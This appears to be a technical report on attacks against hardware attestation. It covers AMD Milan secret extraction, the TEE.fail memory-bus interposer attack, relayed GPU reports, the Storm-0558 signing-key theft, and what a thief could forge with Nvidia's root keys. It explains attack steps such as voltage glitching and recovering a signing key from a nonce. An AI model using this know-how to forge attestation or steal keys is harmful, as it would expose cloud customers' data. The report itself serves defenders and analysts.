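The design works only if *s*₂₅₅ never leaves the boot code. In 2021 Buhren and Krachenfels extracted it from a Milan processor by briefly lowering the chip's supply voltage while the boot code checked the public key for its firmware. Occasionally the voltage drop made the check accept the researchers' key in place of AMD's. They could then sign their own firmware and give it version 255. The boot code applied 255 − 255 = 0 hashes and passed *s*₂₅₅ to the firmware unhashed. From *s*₂₅₅ they could compute the chip's VCEK for every possible version, including versions AMD had not released.

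The equipment was a microcontroller that cost about $30 and a $12 device for rewriting flash memory. In the final tests on Milan, only about 1 attempt in 775 succeeded, but the microcontroller restarted the server after each failure, and a success took 46.5 minutes on average. The same method worked on the two earlier generations. The attacker needs physical access to one SEV processor, which can be their own.

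Raising the minimum version does not stop someone who has *s*₂₅₅, because they can compute the key for whatever version the customer requires. AMD acknowledged the findings but declined to give the researchers an official statement.

Shen and Qin have since used software alone to extract the secret underlying the version-specific secrets in Milan processors. Their attack assumes full control of the server's software, which a cloud provider has. SEV-SNP is supposed to protect customers against an attacker with that control. They began with a flaw AMD disclosed in 2021, which let them run their own code on the secure processor with old firmware. Milan chips cannot refuse an old boot loader, so an attacker can always go back to it. By itself, this gave the researchers only the old version's secret, so customers who required a newer version were still safe, as AMD had intended.

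The researchers then found that AMD had stopped the firmware from reading the secret fuses but not from burning them. This gave them two independent ways to get the secret. In one, they burned the hash of their own public key into an unused field, and the boot code accepted their key as its trust anchor, so they could sign firmware with version 255, as in the 2021 attack. In the other, they worked out the secret bit by bit from whether the chip's derived key changed as they burned each fuse. This ruined the secret stored in the chip, but by then they had a copy.

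AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls the first stage a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and says it does not work on modern firmware. AMD told the researchers that the fuse flaw needed no action either, because an attacker must use the older flaw first. That reply is hard to accept because an attacker who controls a Milan server can reinstall the old firmware. A customer therefore cannot rely on the firmware version in a Milan report unless they have some other reason to trust the machine.

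AMD did respond to a different attack Shen reported on the secure processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), published in August, says that the attack requires physical access and is therefore outside what SEV-SNP is meant to withstand. AMD still released mitigations for its third- to fifth-generation EPYC processors. On Milan, the update left the boot loader's version number unchanged, so that number cannot be used to retire a secret extracted before the update. AMD also lists a "platform info bit", presumably so that customers can check for the mitigation in an attestation report.

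### TEE.fail and Intel's provisioning key

AMD's secure processor keeps its attestation key in private memory. Intel's SGX and TDX keep theirs in the server's main memory, which the CPU encrypts, so the key's safety depends on that encryption.

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that this was not enough. They built an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and lets the user record the traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They built theirs for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. According to The Hacker News (2025), TEE.fail was the first attack of this kind on DDR5, the memory in current servers.

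Researchers had announced two attacks on the older DDR4 memory a few weeks earlier. WireTap, by the same group at Georgia Tech and Purdue, also records traffic. Battering RAM, by a separate team at KU Leuven and Birmingham, exposes secrets by making several memory addresses lead to the same physical location. The interposers cost $50 to $1,000, according to Keysight (2025), which sells electronic test equipment.

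All three attacks exploit deterministic encryption. For a given key *K*, the encrypted data *C* depend only on the original data and their address:

*C* = *E*(*K*, address, data)

If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the same encrypted value appears on the memory bus twice. An observer who can't decrypt anything can still recognise repetitions and gradually build a dictionary matching encrypted values with known ones. SGX on consumer processors had avoided this by encrypting differently at each write. Intel dropped that protection on servers as it increased the memory SGX could protect from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

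The researchers used the dictionary to extract the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). Every SGX or TDX processor has one, and Intel issues a certificate for it. Both technologies depend on the PCK because it certifies the attestation keys that sign their reports.

To sign something, the processor picks a fresh random number *k* and uses pieces of it to look up values in a table in memory. By recognising the encrypted table entries, the researchers could reconstruct *k*. In this signature scheme, ECDSA, a signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *σ*. Anyone who knows *k*, the signature and the hash *h* of the signed message can calculate the private key *d*:

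*d* = (*σ* · *k* − *h*) / *r* (mod *n*)

where *n* is a public constant. The researchers needed to observe only one signing operation.

The server had Intel's highest status, "UpToDate", meaning it had the security updates Intel required. The researchers used the server's PCK to certify their own attestation keys, which let them sign any SGX or TDX report. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, says that the attack took about 15 minutes and that a forged TDX report with nonsensical measurements still passed as UpToDate.

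AMD's processors have the same weakness in their memory encryption. On Zen 5 chips, Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys that a program was using inside a confidential virtual machine, but they did not extract AMD's attestation key. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the server's own software, but it does not stop someone who has attached equipment to the memory bus.

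Some customers' systems expose every user's data if a single machine is compromised. Secret Network, a blockchain for confidential transactions, gives the same master key to every computer that validates transactions. The researchers extracted a private key from the enclave of one of these computers and used it to get the master key.

### A GPU report from another computer

The researchers also passed Nvidia's GPU attestation while running AI programs with no protection. They had no Nvidia key and used a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer.

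An H100's report shows that a genuine Nvidia GPU is running approved firmware, but not which computer the GPU is in. The customer has to learn that from the CPU's report, which should show that a protected virtual machine is running the expected software, including the part that communicates with the local GPU. If the CPU's report is false, the link between the two is missing. An attack of this kind would go as follows:

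1. The attacker runs the customer's program on an unprotected computer and forges a TDX report for it.
2. The customer sends a random number and asks for the GPU's report.
3. The attacker passes the number to a genuine GPU elsewhere and returns the report that it signs.
4. The customer finds valid Nvidia signatures, the right measurements and the right random number, and accepts the report.

The random number rules out an old report, but not a new one from somewhere else.

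Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this with dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running software in TDX virtual machines. They attacked a service for programming notebooks and a chat interface for a language model. The computer's owner could read everything users typed, even though users received false proof that nobody could.

Nvidia has little to revoke in this case, because its keys are safe and the GPU worked correctly. If Nvidia revoked the certificate of the GPU that supplied the report, the attacker could use another GPU. Customers who rent a confidential H100 therefore rely on the CPU vendor's attestation as much as on Nvidia's.

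### How vendors and their customers responded

Intel's announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), names its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6, and repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says the company plans no mitigations. Intel told the researchers that it could not change the memory encryption with a microcode update, so the weakness in existing chips is permanent. A later Intel document (2026) describes a TDX mode with cryptographic integrity checks, which detect changes to memory. These checks would probably not stop the TEE.fail attack, because it only reads memory.

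Treating physical attacks as out of scope makes sense for a program that runs in a guarded data centre, since an attacker would have to get an interposer past the guards and into the right server. But an attacker who only wants to forge attestation reports can extract a key from a processor at home and use it to deceive customers anywhere, even if the server they intended to use is well guarded.

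Customers need to know whose building the server is in, and an ordinary TDX report does not show that. The Ritual engineer points out that anybody can run Google's published firmware for confidential virtual machines at home and get a TDX report that looks just like one from Google's cloud. Microsoft's Azure adds its own certificate, which identifies the machine as part of Azure.

The problem was most urgent for blockchain networks that let anyone with a valid report join. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response to the attacks either already had further restrictions or added them. Secret Network, for example, now admits computers in Azure automatically but requires others to be on an approved list or win a vote.

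A list of known processors changes the customer's rule. The chip *c* must be on a list *L* as well as having the vendor's certificate:

accept only if the signature is valid and *c* is in *L*

This works against a stolen device key because the vendor's certificate ties that key to the identifier of one chip. An attacker who extracts the key of their own server can forge reports only in that server's name, and it won't be on the list. (A thief with the vendor's CA key could put a listed chip's identifier in a false certificate.) Sakurai compares several ways of vouching for a machine:

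| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, by certifying a special key for a registered cloud provider | Covers only SEV-SNP and seems to be for cloud providers only |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Covers only SGX and TDX |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a separate security module | The module has weaknesses of its own and takes 0.3 to 0.55 seconds to respond |
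| Proof of Cloud | A group of organisations that inspect machines and vote | Registering each machine is expensive |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation, by signing the identifiers of its processors | Still a prototype |

Sakurai proposed TEE Anchor, so the comparison is not neutral. TEE Anchor adds only about five milliseconds to the check. As with the other schemes, the customer has to trust whoever vouches for the machine to keep attackers away from it.

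Intel made some progress with its ownership scheme in 2026. In July, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) set out a draft format for a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's support forum, announced the first version of a tool that extracts the identifiers for owners to sign. Once these statements are in use, any hosting company could vouch for its own Intel servers, and customers could get that assurance without choosing one of the large clouds.

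Lists cannot help if someone extracted a chip's key before the current owner bought the chip. Intel's chips have an SGX factory reset that creates a new platform identity, and Sakurai suggests that organisations use it when they install a machine. AMD stores the secret in fuses, so a used Milan processor cannot get a new secret if a former owner extracted the original.

### What revocation would cost

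A vendor or customer can respond to a stolen device key by rejecting one chip, every chip with old firmware or a whole generation of processors.

| What is no longer acceptable | Who loses attestation | What the attacker needs next |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | Its owner | The key of another chip |
| Firmware below a certain version | Owners who have not updated | A key for the newer version |
| A processor generation | Every owner of those processors | A chip from a generation that customers still accept |

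Revoking one chip is easy and may not affect honest owners, since the attacker probably owns the chip. But somebody has to discover the theft first, and a forged report looks genuine. A customer who realises that a report is false knows which chip to report, because the forgery contains the identifier of the chip whose key signed it. Sakurai adds that the vendor may take time to act on a report, whereas an organisation with its own list can remove a machine at once. After a revocation, the attacker can buy another processor and reuse the same equipment. Each new attempt therefore costs about as much as a server processor, which would discourage a hobbyist more than a government.

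Rejecting old firmware works well when an update fixes the flaw, because updated servers get new keys or a new status and can stay in use. Intel calls this process a TCB recovery, after the trusted computing base, the components whose correctness everything else depends on. By February 2026, Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* had numbered these recoveries up to 21. Intel cannot use this process against TEE.fail because no update fixes the memory encryption. The researchers took the PCK from a server that already had the highest status.

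The remaining option is to reject the whole generation. On the H100, Nvidia could do this by revoking the CA certificate for that chip model. For TEE.fail, Intel would have to withdraw trust from every Xeon generation listed in its announcement. Everyone who owns those processors would lose SGX and TDX attestation, including cloud providers whose servers no attacker has touched. Customers with confidential GPUs in those servers would lose the CPU's half of the proof. Many could not simply move to AMD, because its processors also encrypt memory deterministically.

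Customers can reject Milan chips without waiting for AMD, because AMD has a separate root key for each processor generation. A verifier that removed the Milan root would reject all reports from those chips, whatever version the reports listed. That would protect the customer from anyone who has extracted a Milan secret, but it would also shut out every honest provider that still uses Milan servers. A list of known machines is much less disruptive, provided the customer trusts the people who run them.

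## The stolen Microsoft key that forged cloud logins

In May and June 2023, a Chinese espionage group read the email of senior US officials by forging login tokens with a key stolen from Microsoft. Once Microsoft identified the key, it shut the group out of government and company mailboxes within about a day, and customers didn't have to do anything. It could act quickly because it ran the mail servers that checked the signatures. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft has not established how or when the group got it. Nvidia's remote attestation service also signs statements that other computers trust, so a similar theft could happen there.

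### How the forged logins worked

When someone signs in to a cloud email service, an identity server checks their password and issues a token, a small signed file that identifies them. The mail server doesn't receive the password and only checks the token's signature with the identity server's public key. According to Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023), someone with the private key can therefore forge a token for any user, and the mail server will accept it.

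Microsoft called the group Storm-0558. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) says the group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and R. Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It could have opened almost any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, but seems to have chosen few targets to reduce the risk of discovery.

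The State Department discovered the intrusion. It paid for a premium licence that included a log of every access to its mailboxes, and its security staff had written their own rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual access. The rule had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft on 16 June. Few of the other victims had the log. Microsoft could switch it on for them but couldn't recover records of earlier access.

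At first Microsoft assumed the group was stealing genuine tokens from infected devices. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices on the same theory. Microsoft's analysts then found the access did not match any token in the company's records, and on 26 June they realised somebody else was signing tokens with a Microsoft key.

### Why a key from 2016 still worked

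Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. It belonged to the system for consumer accounts such as Outlook.com, where staff replaced signing keys infrequently and by hand. Microsoft had automated key replacement for its business customers and planned to do the same for consumers. After a manual key change contributed to a major cloud outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing the consumer keys altogether. It had no automatic alert to tell staff how old the keys were.

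Stopping key rotation probably looked safer at the time, because a failed rotation locks customers out immediately, whereas an old key causes no visible trouble until someone steals it. The Board nevertheless criticised Microsoft for stopping and for not prioritising automatic rotation.

Regular rotation limits the damage even from a theft that nobody notices. If a company replaces its key every *T* days, and its servers accept the old key for another *d* days during the changeover, then

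time for which a stolen key works ≤ *T* + *d*

The Board suggests monthly rotation as an example. If the old and new keys overlapped by a week, a stolen key would work for less than six weeks, whereas Microsoft's servers accepted the 2016 key for about seven years. The six-week limit holds only if the servers stop accepting the old key and the thief cannot steal the new one in the same way.

### Why a consumer key opened government mailboxes

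A consumer key should have worked only for consumer accounts. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains how it came to work for organisations too. In September 2018 the company began publishing its consumer and business public keys at one shared address to help applications that served both kinds of customer. It also supplied code that checked a token's signature but not whether the key was the right kind for the account. Microsoft's documentation left that second check to developers.

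The developers of the mail system switched to the shared address in 2022 and assumed that the supplied code did all the checking. In effect, their servers applied this rule:

accept if Verify(*K*, hash(token), signature) = yes for some published key *K*

The servers should also have checked that the key *K* was meant for that type of account. The cryptography worked as designed, but the servers accepted *K* for a purpose Microsoft had never given it.

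The key seems to have become more useful after Microsoft should have retired it. If Storm-0558 stole it in 2021, the group probably couldn't have used it to open Exchange Online mailboxes until the mail system changed in 2022. A company that judges a stolen key by its intended use may therefore underestimate what the thief can do with it.

Other applications may have had the same flaw. The security company Wiz concluded that the key could sign tokens for many types of application beyond the email services Microsoft had named. Microsoft told the Board that its logs showed an intrusion only into Exchange Online.

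### How the group got the key

Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations, including an insider and a quantum computer able to break the cryptography. In September 2023 it published the one it considered most probable. According to that account, the consumer signing system crashed in April 2021 and saved a copy of its memory, known as a crash dump. A software fault left the key in this file, which staff then moved to the corporate network for debugging. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who had access to the file.

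Microsoft had not found any crash dump that contained the key. It realised soon after publication that its account was inaccurate and told the Board so in November, but did not correct it publicly until 12 March 2024. In the correction, Microsoft kept a more general version as its leading hypothesis, in which the key left the secure signing system through operational errors and the group reached it through the engineer's account.

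Some circumstantial evidence supports a theft in 2021. Storm-0558 was in Microsoft's corporate network between April and August of that year. It had compromised the engineer's device before Microsoft bought the engineer's employer, the networking company Affirmed Networks, in 2020. Once inside, it looked for documents about identity systems. This is also the group's only other known intrusion into Microsoft's network. But Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting the two intrusions, and its logs don't go back far enough to settle the matter.

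If the 2021 date is right, the theft went unnoticed for about two years. The Board could not rule out that the group had taken other keys as well. Microsoft replaced all its consumer signing keys, which would have made any stolen copies of them useless.

### Disabling the key

Microsoft's own chronology shows how little it needed from anyone else.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 June | The State Department reports unusual access |
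| 26 June | Microsoft identifies the forged tokens; its webmail servers stop a method the group used to renew them |
| 27 June | The webmail servers reject tokens signed with the stolen key, which ends access to organisations' mail |
| 29 June | Microsoft finishes replacing its consumer signing keys |
| 3 July | Microsoft blocks remaining tokens for the affected consumer accounts |

The Board says Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, but it also says Microsoft identified the key's role on or about 26 June. These dates are hard to reconcile, so Microsoft's own dates are more plausible.

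Most of the delay came before Microsoft understood the problem, which it could then fix by changing only its own servers. By comparison, when Microsoft removed the certificate authority eMudhra's roots in October and November 2026 after a key compromise, the timing depended on the product and how each device got its updates (Microsoft, 2026).

Withdrawing the stolen key also helped Microsoft identify the attackers' later activity, although it couldn't recover the emails they had already taken. Genuine systems no longer signed with the key, so every new signature came from the attackers. Microsoft watched them try to make tokens, fail and go back to phishing (tricking people into giving away their login details).

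### An attestation service is also a signer

Nvidia's remote attestation service issues its results as signed tokens that other applications rely on, according to Nvidia's *Introduction* to the service. For example, Nvidia's setup instructions describe a server that holds secrets and may release the key to an encrypted program only after the attestation succeeds.

Someone who stole the service's signing key could forge a token recording that a GPU had passed when no GPU was present. They would not need any chip's identity key or the firmware signing key. Storm-0558 did something similar with logins, though no such theft from Nvidia is publicly known.

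The forgery would be easier if the computer being checked fetches the token and passes it on, because a dishonest operator can substitute a forged one. In Nvidia's setup instructions, the server that holds the secrets contacts the remote service itself. Intel describes a similar setup, where its own attestation service forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia and checks the signature on the reply. In either case, a thief would also have to intercept or redirect the connection.

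Nvidia could replace this key much faster than a trust anchor in a chip. It publishes the matching public key at a web address, so it could start signing with a new key and replace the public key at that address. However, unlike Microsoft with its mail servers, Nvidia doesn't run all the computers that check its tokens. A customer's server that keeps a copy of the old public key will accept forged tokens until it fetches the new one.

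The customer's software must also get the key from a known address, because a forged token can include the address of the forger's own key. Intel's documentation for its attestation tokens therefore recommends downloading the keys from the service's known address and treating any address in the token as advisory.

The mistake about the key's scope could also recur. Nvidia's service covers both GPUs and the switches that connect them, and its reply contains an overall result and a separate token for each device. A customer has to check that the result is for the expected devices and includes the random number sent with the request. Software that checked only the signature could accept a genuine result for the wrong machine.

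Nvidia would also face the pressure that led Microsoft to abandon rotation. If Nvidia's service is unavailable, Intel's service returns no token for requests that depend on it. A badly handled key change could also stop customers from starting confidential work on working GPUs. Nvidia would be more tempted to keep an old key in use as more customers came to depend on the service.

Customers who use Nvidia's local verifier don't rely on this signing key. The remote verifier adds it to the keys that customers must trust, but has the advantage of running outside the machine it checks. Nvidia calls the remote option the most secure one in *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. Replacing the signing key would not help with a stolen firmware-signing or device-identity key, whose trust anchors are elsewhere, or recover any secrets that a customer had already released to a forger.

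### What Microsoft has changed

The Board found that other cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. Where possible, Google records each token it issues, so its servers can reject a correctly signed token that has no record. Oracle gives each customer a separate key pair, which limits what any one stolen key can open. Google's method would be difficult for Nvidia to copy in full. The Board notes that it does not work for outside services that rely on a cloud company's identity system, and Nvidia's tokens often go to outside services.

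Microsoft says it has now automated the key rotation it stopped in 2021. Its consumer and business systems generate, store and automatically rotate token-signing keys in a managed hardware security module service, according to its *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024). In April 2025, The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (2025) reported that Microsoft had also moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines and was moving the business one, Entra ID. This should make it harder to copy a key while the service is running. Physical attacks such as TEE.fail are less of a concern because Microsoft guards the building.

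By November 2025, about 95% of the virtual machines that sign for Entra ID had moved, according to Microsoft. Its standard code libraries were checking more than 94% of Entra ID tokens within the company, which reduces the chance that another team will forget to check a key's scope. Microsoft also said it had divided signing keys into narrower scopes for "many key types", but gave no percentage.

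Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says that, in its wider security programme, three objectives have reached their target, three are nearly complete and twelve have made significant progress. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) puts the isolation of credentials that could cross between separate environments at 98.7%, up from about 98% in November. These are Microsoft's own measurements, and they cover much more than signing keys. Microsoft doesn't know how Storm-0558 got the key, so the figures cannot show that it has closed the route the group used. In 2025, Charlie Bell, Microsoft's head of security, described the key-storage changes as a defence against methods the company suspects the group used.

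Microsoft now aims to keep security logs for at least two years. That might still have been too short in this case, because logs from April 2021 would have been gone by the time the State Department raised the alarm in June 2023. The Board recommends keeping records of access to a signing key while the key is in use and for at least two years after it expires.

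## What a thief could forge with each of a GPU vendor's root keys

A thief with a GPU vendor's firmware-signing key could run altered firmware on real GPUs, but a customer who checks attestation might notice. If the thief also had the manifest-signing key, the customer's check would pass. A device-identity CA's key would be enough by itself to pass the check, because its holder can certify GPUs that do not exist. This analysis is of a hypothetical case based on Nvidia's H100. There is no public report of anyone stealing such keys from Nvidia, and the certificates Lapsus$ took in 2022 were for signing drivers.

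### A cloud with 10,000 GPUs

Suppose a cloud operator has 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 servers. A program called the cluster scheduler decides which servers run each job. One customer uploads a secret AI model in encrypted form to run there. The customer's own computer, outside the cloud, will release the decryption key only after checking a report from the server's CPU and one from each GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes this combination of checks for Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs.

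The customer accepts a GPU if:

1. the signature on its report leads back to the vendor's device-identity root,
2. the measurements in the report match the manifests, and
3. the signatures on the manifests lead back to the vendor's manifest root.

We assume that the thief controls some of the servers, perhaps as a corrupt administrator, and obtains one vendor key at a time. A vendor key alone is of little use, because the thief still needs a way to deliver forged firmware or reports. We also assume that the CPU's attestation is sound, although TEE.fail showed that this is not always true.

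### The firmware-signing key

With the firmware-signing key, the thief can make a GPU accept altered firmware. An obvious target is the GSP, the GPU's control processor. Gu and colleagues found that it negotiates the keys that encrypt traffic between the GPU and the customer's virtual machine, so altered GSP firmware could copy those keys. The driver inside the virtual machine supplies the GSP's firmware, but first places it in memory that the rest of the server can change. The GPU normally rejects any substitute that Nvidia has not signed, but the thief could sign one with the stolen key.

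The customer may still notice. Let *f* be Nvidia's firmware and *f*′ the thief's version. Both have valid signatures, but their hashes differ:

hash(*f*′) ≠ hash(*f*)

If the report contains hash(*f*′), the customer won't find it in Nvidia's manifest and will keep the decryption key. This works only if:

- code that the thief can't replace measures the first altered component before running it;
- the altered firmware can neither change that measurement nor use the device identity key;
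- the customer compares the measurement with an honest manifest and refuses a GPU that doesn't match.

The H100 appears to meet the first condition, since its attestation key depends on a measurement of the firmware. Altered firmware should therefore get a different key, and the certificate for that key should contain the altered firmware's hash. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a similar arrangement for BlueField-3, a processor for data-centre networks. One certificate contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first replaceable firmware, and another contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. If the first replaceable firmware were altered, it could falsify the measurements of whatever it loads, but its own hash would already be in the first certificate. The verifier must therefore check the certificate as well as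 the report.

Public descriptions of the H100 don't show whether it meets the second condition. According to Gu and colleagues' summary of Nvidia's patents, only the SEC2 security processor can access the device identity key. If SEC2's permanent boot code uses the key and then locks it, altered firmware can't misuse it. But if SEC2's replaceable firmware can still sign with the key, the thief could create a new attestation key and certify it as belonging to *f*. With only the firmware-signing key, the thief could then defeat the customer's check on every GPU they control.

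Caliptra, an open design for the root of trust inside data-centre chips, addresses this danger. The threat model in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* assumes that an attacker who wants the chip's most valuable secrets controls all its replaceable code, including Caliptra's own, so the secrets must stay in hardware that software can't read. According to a draft specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs, Caliptra's read-only boot code uses the device identity key, not its replaceable firmware. Without such protection, one extracted secret can defeat measurement altogether, as Shen and Qin showed on AMD's Milan processors.

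Even on a GPU that meets all three conditions, measurement helps only the customers who check it. The operator's other customers would run their jobs on altered firmware without knowing. A customer who checks might still dismiss the warning, since incomplete manifests have caused genuine GPUs to fail attestation.

### The manifest-signing key

With the manifest-signing key, the thief can change what the customer accepts but cannot run new firmware, because the GPU checks firmware with a different key. The thief would probably gain most from old, genuine firmware that Nvidia has withdrawn because of a flaw. The thief could list that version in a new manifest, under a certificate that Nvidia has not revoked. If the GPU will still start the old firmware, the thief can then exploit the flaw while the GPU passes attestation.

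Measurements can also cover a chip's settings. CHIPS Alliance says a root of trust should measure whether debugging is on, since some debugging functions let an operator read a customer's unencrypted data. A thief could forge a manifest that lists the measurements of a GPU with debugging on as normal, and the GPU would pass unless the verifier checks for debugging separately. The thief could also publish manifests with wrong values, so that uncompromised GPUs fail verification and customers can't start work.

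A false manifest must first reach the customer's verifier. If the verifier downloads manifests directly from Nvidia, the thief has to break into Nvidia's server or redirect the connection. The thief's task is easier at sites that keep local copies. Normally it doesn't matter who runs the local store, because the signatures expose any change, but an operator with the stolen key could change a manifest and sign it again.

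Expiry dates might do little to limit the damage. The wiki of the IETF, which develops internet standards, includes Nvidia's certificate for signing the manifests of its ConnectX-7 network card. The certificate is valid for 15 years.

With both the firmware and manifest keys, the thief can defeat the GPU's check and then the customer's. If *M*′ is a false manifest that lists the altered firmware, then

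Verify(firmware public key, hash(*f*′), σ₁) = yes, so the GPU starts *f*′

hash(*f*′) is in *M*′ and Verify(manifest public key, hash(*M*′), σ₂) = yes, so the customer accepts *f*′

The GPU is real, its identity certificate is genuine and the measurement is accurate. Better protection for the identity key wouldn't help.

The remaining clue is that *M*′ differs from the manifest Nvidia published for the same version. A customer who had kept the earlier manifest could notice the difference. An honest operator could also notice something wrong if the eight GPUs in one server reported a measurement that none of the other 9,992 GPUs reported.

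### The device-identity keys

A thief with a device-identity CA's key can create a new key pair and certify it as the identity of an H100. A program on an ordinary computer can then sign reports in that GPU's name, with measurements copied from Nvidia's genuine manifests. These reports pass all the customer's checks, even though the thief has neither of the other keys.

The customer's virtual machine would negotiate encryption keys with the false GPU and send it the model. To return correct answers, the thief could pass the work to a real GPU with its protection turned off. Imitating the H100's interface well enough would take a lot of engineering, because much of it is undocumented, but the thief would have to do it only once. The CPU's report can be genuine in this attack, whereas the TEE.fail demonstration also needed a false CPU report.

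A stolen key could do more damage on newer hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, describes Trusted I/O, which lets an attested device read and write a virtual machine's private memory directly. Without it, data must pass through a shared buffer. A counterfeit device that passed attestation might therefore reach data the customer never meant to send to the GPU.

The thief can also create as many identities as they like. They could add 2,000 imaginary GPUs to the 10,000 real ones, or pass off cheaper chips as H100s.

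Nvidia's certificate-status service might not expose the counterfeits. *X.509 Internet Public Key Infrastructure Online Certificate Status Protocol* (Santesson, Myers and colleagues, 2013) defines the protocol the service uses. Under it, the answer "good" means that no current certificate with the requested serial number is revoked, but doesn't necessarily mean that the CA ever issued one. The standard lets a CA answer "revoked" for a number it never issued, but doesn't require this.

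CAs for public websites follow a stricter rule and may not answer "good" for certificates they don't know. The rule is a response to the 2011 attack on DigiNotar, a Dutch CA whose systems intruders used to issue false certificates. Compliance took time, and one Estonian CA was still planning its correction for October 2017, according to a discussion on Mozilla's bug tracker. Nvidia runs a private system for its own devices, and its API documentation does not specify how the service answers for serial numbers that Nvidia never issued.

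Even the stricter rule has a gap. In Nvidia's example, the query identifies a certificate by its issuer and serial number, and leaves out the device's public key. A thief could give a forged certificate the same serial number as a real GPU's certificate and get the answer "good". If Nvidia then revoked that number, the real GPU would fail the check too.

### Lists of manufactured chips

A list of the public keys of every GPU the vendor has made would close this gap. Copying a real GPU's public key wouldn't help the thief, because the matching private key is inside that GPU. The steps that Gu and colleagues traced for the H100 don't include checking such a list.

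Google keeps such a list for Titan, a security chip that it puts in its servers and other data-centre equipment. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* (2025) explains how chips get onto the list. During manufacture, each Titan generates its own secret and burns it into its fuses. A second Titan, called the Scribe, collects the new chip's public key and signs a record of it, without receiving the secret. Google stores the record in a database. When a machine with a Titan joins Google's network, Google checks the chip's public key against these records.

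A thief might then try to add false records, so Google also protects the Scribe's signing key. The Scribe holds the key only in memory that is erased when the power goes off, and must fetch an encrypted copy from Google each time it starts. Anyone who removed the Scribe from the factory would get a device without the key. Google further protects the database with offline keys that several people must cooperate to use, according to Google Cloud. A list still can't expose someone who has extracted the secret of a real, listed chip.

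Operators can make their own lists. The Open Compute Project's draft, whose contributors work for AMD, Nvidia, Google and Broadcom, describes how an operator could enroll each device on arrival by issuing it the operator's own certificate. The operator relies on the vendor's CA only during enrollment. An operator that had enrolled 9,000 of its 10,000 GPUs before the theft could keep trusting those 9,000, but would need other evidence, such as delivery records, for the last 1,000. But customers who don't trust the operator would need a list from somebody else.

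Governments might want a list that didn't depend on the vendor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests monitoring AI chips from the fabrication plant onwards, and considers this feasible because the supply chain is narrow. A count at the plants would show whether more GPUs were presenting an identity than had been produced. To pick out the counterfeits, inspectors would also have to record each chip's public key.

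### Losing an intermediate CA or the root

The damage depends on which identity CA's key the thief steals. If the key belongs to a provisioner CA, which certifies individual GPUs, Nvidia can revoke that CA's certificate, and verifiers will reject the counterfeits when they next check the certificate's status.

They will also reject every real GPU that the provisioner certified. If four provisioners had each certified a quarter of the operator's GPUs, 2,500 would fail attestation. Nvidia can't exempt certificates dated before the theft, because the thief can write any date into a forged one. It would have to issue new certificates for the real GPUs, which could keep their fused keys. If the H100 stores its certificate in write-protected memory, as Nvidia's ConnectX-9 network card does, verifiers would need to get the new certificates from somewhere other than the GPU.

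Revoking intermediate CAs would not stop a thief who has the root key, because the thief could create new ones. Nvidia would have to replace the copy of the root certificate in its own attestation service, in Intel's, and in every customer's local verifier, including those at sites with no outside connection. Any verifier that still had the old certificate would keep accepting counterfeits.

A stolen CA key also weakens certificate status checks. Under the standard, a CA can sign the answers about certificates it has issued, or certify another key to do so. A thief with a provisioner's key who could intercept the query could answer "good" for their own forgeries. They couldn't do this for the provisioner's own certificate, because that answer depends on the CA above it. With the root key, the thief could forge answers at every level below the root.

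### From the GPU to the customer's secrets

Servers can refuse to work with a bad GPU if they are configured to check for one. According to Google Cloud, Google ties its servers' credentials to a policy that lists the permitted firmware and software. An operator could include GPU measurements in a similar policy, so that a server with altered GPU firmware could not identify itself to the rest of the network. The policy would not help if the operator took the permitted values from a false manifest.

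The cluster scheduler usually needs only a record that a server has passed its checks. If ten of the 1,250 servers had altered GPUs and wrongly passed, a job placed at random on eight servers would include at least one of them with probability

1 − (1240/1250 × 1239/1249 × … × 1233/1243) ≈ 6%

A thief who controlled the scheduler could raise this to 100% by choosing the servers. One altered GPU could expose part of a job even if the others were sound. In confidential mode, Nvidia's GPUs encrypt the data they send to each other, but each GPU in the job must be able to decrypt its share.

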